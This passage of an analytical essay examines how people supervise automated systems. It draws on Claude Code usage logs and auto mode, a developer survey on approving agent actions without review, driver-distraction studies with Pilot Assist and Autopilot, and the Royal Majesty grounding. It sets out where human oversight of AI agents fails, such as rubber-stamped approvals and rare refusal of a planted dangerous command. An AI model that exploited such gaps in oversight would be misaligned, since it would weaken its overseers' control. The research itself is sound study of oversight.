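Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so there is little to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Some simple arithmetic shows that this could account for the whole rise. Suppose people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve by hand and 21 per cent when approval is automatic, whatever their experience:

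- New users: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5 per cent
- Experienced users: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9 per cent

These two rates are invented to fit the totals, and the calculation assumes both kinds of session have the same number of turns. Interruption rates for each approval mode would show whether the calculation is right. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In either case, a model needs separate decisions about how to supervise and when to step in.

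An interruption is a poor sign of distrust. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions classified by Anthropic's own model, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). In another 19 per cent, the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. An operator who trusts the agent completely could interrupt it for any of these reasons.

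Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, because it made fewer mistakes, or both.

Anthropic also examined agents that its customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Involvement would have risen with complexity if people simply demanded more trust before delegating harder work. Approving every step of a long task takes a lot of time, and experienced users may bring the harder tasks, so either could explain the drop. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

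Self-selection also weakens the comparison by experience. Users who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had probably left long before then. Some of the apparent growth in automatic approval may therefore come from cautious users dropping out rather than from users becoming more willing to delegate. Following the same people from their first session would distinguish these two explanations.

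### Approving without looking

A logged approval doesn't show whether the user read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to act but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. Users may also reject a plan to improve it, without losing trust in the agent.

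To measure how well people check, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason than most users to be careful, because the code was not their own, and Anthropic was using the result to argue for a product change. Still, modellers should hesitate to count every manual approval as verification. In the earlier floor-search example, where each check deducted 1.5 points, checking would never be the best choice if it caught so few errors.

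*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a privileged command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. So did 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

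Developers who gave their agents more autonomy generally also approved more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with more safeguards. This is less reassuring than the rise in interruptions in Anthropic's logs, but both findings can be true, because someone may watch for an agent that misunderstands the task and still miss a command that exposes a password. Among the developers, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

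Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. A simulation in which news of a failure always makes operators more cautious would not reproduce this pattern.

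The survey also gives a rough idea of how autonomy varies, because developers rated how much they gave agents in 11 activities on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variance, and differences between activities only 2.1 per cent. Like the Milan students' choices, this supports giving simulated operators different thresholds. But the remaining 70 per cent includes differences in how each developer varied autonomy across activities, as well as measurement error. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable oversight, reports from another survey that the same programmer may want strict control over some files or actions and much less over others.

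These data are self-reported, and the sample was hard to assemble. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and discarded almost two-thirds, mostly because people had finished too quickly. Logs avoid these problems but cannot show what a user read or thought, so the best study would combine logs with questions to the same users.

### Defaults and employers

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second program checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous, so the user no longer has to approve every action. People who had set a different default kept it, though some saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to switch.

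Because the default changed in mid-August, the log shows a user who never opens the settings approving actions by hand in July and delegating the approvals in September. Their trust may not have changed, but a researcher who estimated θ from this log would conclude that their threshold had dropped sharply in mid-August. The February study has the opposite bias, since the old default made new users look cautious. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing the settings to suit preferences they already had.

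Employers can decide whether to delegate before an operator makes any choice, because administrators can set a default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A simulation in which each employee compared trust with self-confidence would give a plausible explanation for a decision that the company made for them.

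The software can also end delegation. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the checking program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic set this sharp threshold, which depends on blocked actions rather than the user's trust. A modeller who saw only the change of mode might mistake it for the user losing trust in the agent.

A change of default alters the effort of delegating without altering what the agent can do, which makes the logs harder to interpret but is also useful to researchers. They could ask people to rate their trust shortly before such a change and then see who switches back. If those with low trust do, trust matters even when the default works against it. If hardly anyone does, the default explains more than trust. Auto mode would be an imperfect test because its safety check also gives people a new reason to delegate.

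### The same drivers over four weeks

Partial automation in a car controls speed and steering, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In the terms used for AI agents, a driver who watches the road is verifying the system's work, and one who looks at a phone has moved towards full delegation without permission.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each. The study came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Participants drove a Volvo S90 with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist and used it as they liked. Analysts coded video from motorways and similar roads for distractions such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating and grooming.

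The study took place between 2016 and 2019, and Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during that time. Reagan and colleagues therefore split the drivers into group A (before both updates), group B (between them) and group C (after both). The shares of driving time below come from the published hours:

| Group | Weeks | Driving time with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted driving manually |
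|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 8% | 5.7% | 12.1% |
| A | 3–4 | 6% | 18.8% | 16.8% |
| B | 1–2 | 13% | 7.4% | 12.8% |
| B | 3–4 | 6% | 24.7% | 9.6% |
| C | 1–2 | 44% | 31.8% | 15.2% |
| C | 3–4 | 24% | 33.7% | 18.7% |

All three groups used Pilot Assist for a smaller share of their driving in the second fortnight. Yet in groups A and B, drivers' distraction during use more than tripled. As with the coding agent, one trust value moving in one direction cannot explain both changes, because growing trust fits the rise in distraction but not the decline in use.

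Drivers may have moved in different directions. Reagan and colleagues, discussing an earlier analysis of group A, suggested that some people tried the system cautiously and then gave it up. Suppose a cautious driver is distracted for 5 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist and another driver for 25 per cent. If they use it equally, the combined figure is 15 per cent. If the cautious driver then cuts back to a tenth of the total use, the figure rises to 23 per cent, although neither driver has become more distracted. A simulation of one average driver would not show this change in who uses the system.

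The increases are also based on very little driving. In the second fortnight, group A used Pilot Assist for only about an hour and group B for about 36 minutes. Group A's increase in overall distraction was not statistically significant, although its increase in driving with both hands off the wheel was. Group B's overall increase was significant, but the rise in the odds of distraction could have been as small as 20 per cent or as large as nearly sixteenfold.

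Group C provides more hours of data. From the start, its drivers were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist. The updates may have contributed, but these drivers were also recruited under different criteria and drove more on motorways. Their training emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups had heard more about its limits. Any of these differences could have affected both their trust and their habits.

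The analysis does not include trust, so it cannot show whether trust explains the drivers' growing distraction. Participants completed surveys about their attitudes to technology before and after the four weeks, but Reagan and colleagues did not link the answers to behaviour. IIHS's announcement of the first results, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), attributed the distraction to trust. That may be correct, but the announcement infers trust from the same distraction that trust is supposed to explain.

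Regular trust ratings could show whether the drivers who became distracted were those whose trust had risen, and drivers can give them with little interruption. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues asked 20 drivers in a simulator one question about their comfort with the automation at 18 quiet moments, using comfort as an approximation of trust. Some drivers were comfortable from the start, some grew more comfortable throughout, and others grew more comfortable for a while and then levelled off. Drivers using automation on real roads could answer the same question while parked.

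### Learning to satisfy the car

A second study by the same institutions shows how drivers can adapt to a system's rules. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering just over 12,000 miles with its Autopilot system on. If Autopilot detected no force on the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder. If the driver did not respond, the warnings became stronger, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

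Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel. They also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a reminder.

Neither the number of strong warnings nor the number of reminders measures trust, since a driver who knows when the next warning is due can look away for longer without trusting the steering any more than before. A researcher would conclude from the strong warnings alone that these drivers had become more attentive, and from the reminders that they had become less attentive, but about half of all warnings came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

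The lockouts are even less representative, because one driver caused 12 of the 16. On each of those trips, the system ended the delegation against the driver's wishes, so a threshold model would need a rule for what the car allows as well as one for what the driver wants.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston around midday on 9 June 1995. Its autopilot followed a planned route using positions from a GPS receiver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated what went wrong.

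About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable to the GPS antenna came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its earlier position, speed and heading. The NTSB found that the autopilot's program could not detect the change, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind, current and sea. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea slowly pushed the ship west-southwest.

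The following night, the Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, with 1,509 people on board. By then its GPS had been without a satellite signal for more than 30 hours, longer than the 24 hours of drifting that Lee and See describe. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reports that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

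The failure produced some signs. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* describes a small "DR" on the display and a brief alarm that nobody noticed as the ship left harbour. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which finds its position from radio stations on land. On the final evening, according to the trade magazine Professional Mariner, a lookout saw high red lights, but nobody told the master. Another lookout then reported "blue and white water dead ahead", which the second officer acknowledged but did not act on.

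### What a threshold model would have predicted

For most of the voyage, a threshold model predicts what the officers did. Gao and Lee's simulated operator learns how well automation is working by using it. The officers were using the autopilot, and the ship appeared to be on course. Their belief in the system and their trust would therefore have stayed the same, and they would have left the autopilot on.

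Some models would even have predicted that the officers' trust would rise. Suppose an officer starts with α = 90 and β = 10 in Guo and Yang's model, so trust is 0.90, and counts each apparently normal hour as a success that adds 20 to α. After 30 hours, when the ship is furthest off course, α is 690 and trust is at its highest, 690 ÷ 700 = 0.99.

This agreement only weakly supports the threshold. Models in which officers never change mode, or in which they follow company routine, also predict that they will leave the autopilot on. To distinguish these models, researchers need a case in which operators notice a sign of failure.

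The lookouts' reports came closer to that. Bayes' rule shows how much one report should have mattered:

odds of a fault now = odds before × (chance of the report if there is a fault ÷ chance of it if there is none)

Suppose the officer put the chance of a navigation fault at 1 in 1,000, and a report of white water ahead was 50 times as likely if the ship was off course. After such a report, the odds of a fault would be 50 to 999, a probability of about 5 per cent. The officer's trust would still be about 0.95, well above any threshold in the earlier floor-search example. A model with only two options, the autopilot or manual steering, might therefore still predict that the officer would leave the autopilot on.

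The prediction changes when officers can also verify the system's output. At a 5 per cent chance of a fault, a check that would certainly prevent a $7 million loss is worth about $330,000. Even at 1 in 1,000, before any warning, it is worth $7,000, far more than a few minutes of an officer's time. After the grounding, a Loran-C position showed how far the ship was from its track, and the same comparison a few hours earlier could have revealed the error. Checking the GPS was therefore worthwhile even for officers who trusted it enough to keep using it.

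The reason the officers did not make an effective check is harder to establish. They may have considered a fault practically impossible, checked in a way that could not reveal one, or interpreted the warnings to fit the position on the display. BoatTest lists "navigational complacency" among the causes, but Dekker and Hollnagel criticised labels of this kind. Nobody had asked the officers before the accident how much they trusted the system, and anything they said afterwards could reflect what they had learned from the accident.

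The officers also had no control over much of the delegation. They did not design the autopilot, which could not recognise a change in the GPS. The NTSB found that inadequate international standards for training, and for the design, installation and testing of such bridge systems, contributed to the accident. The master could judge only what the officer on watch passed on, so a model with one operator and one trust value would treat people who had seen different evidence as one person.

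Investigators examined the *Royal Majesty*'s voyage because the ship ran aground on a shoal. The manufacturer said that at least 200 other vessels had the same bridge system, according to The Royal Gazette's *A loose wire led to Majesty grounding*. Officers on those vessels may have checked the system just as rarely and reached port because their antenna cables stayed connected. Without records from those voyages, we can't tell whether the *Royal Majesty*'s officers relied on their system more than others did.
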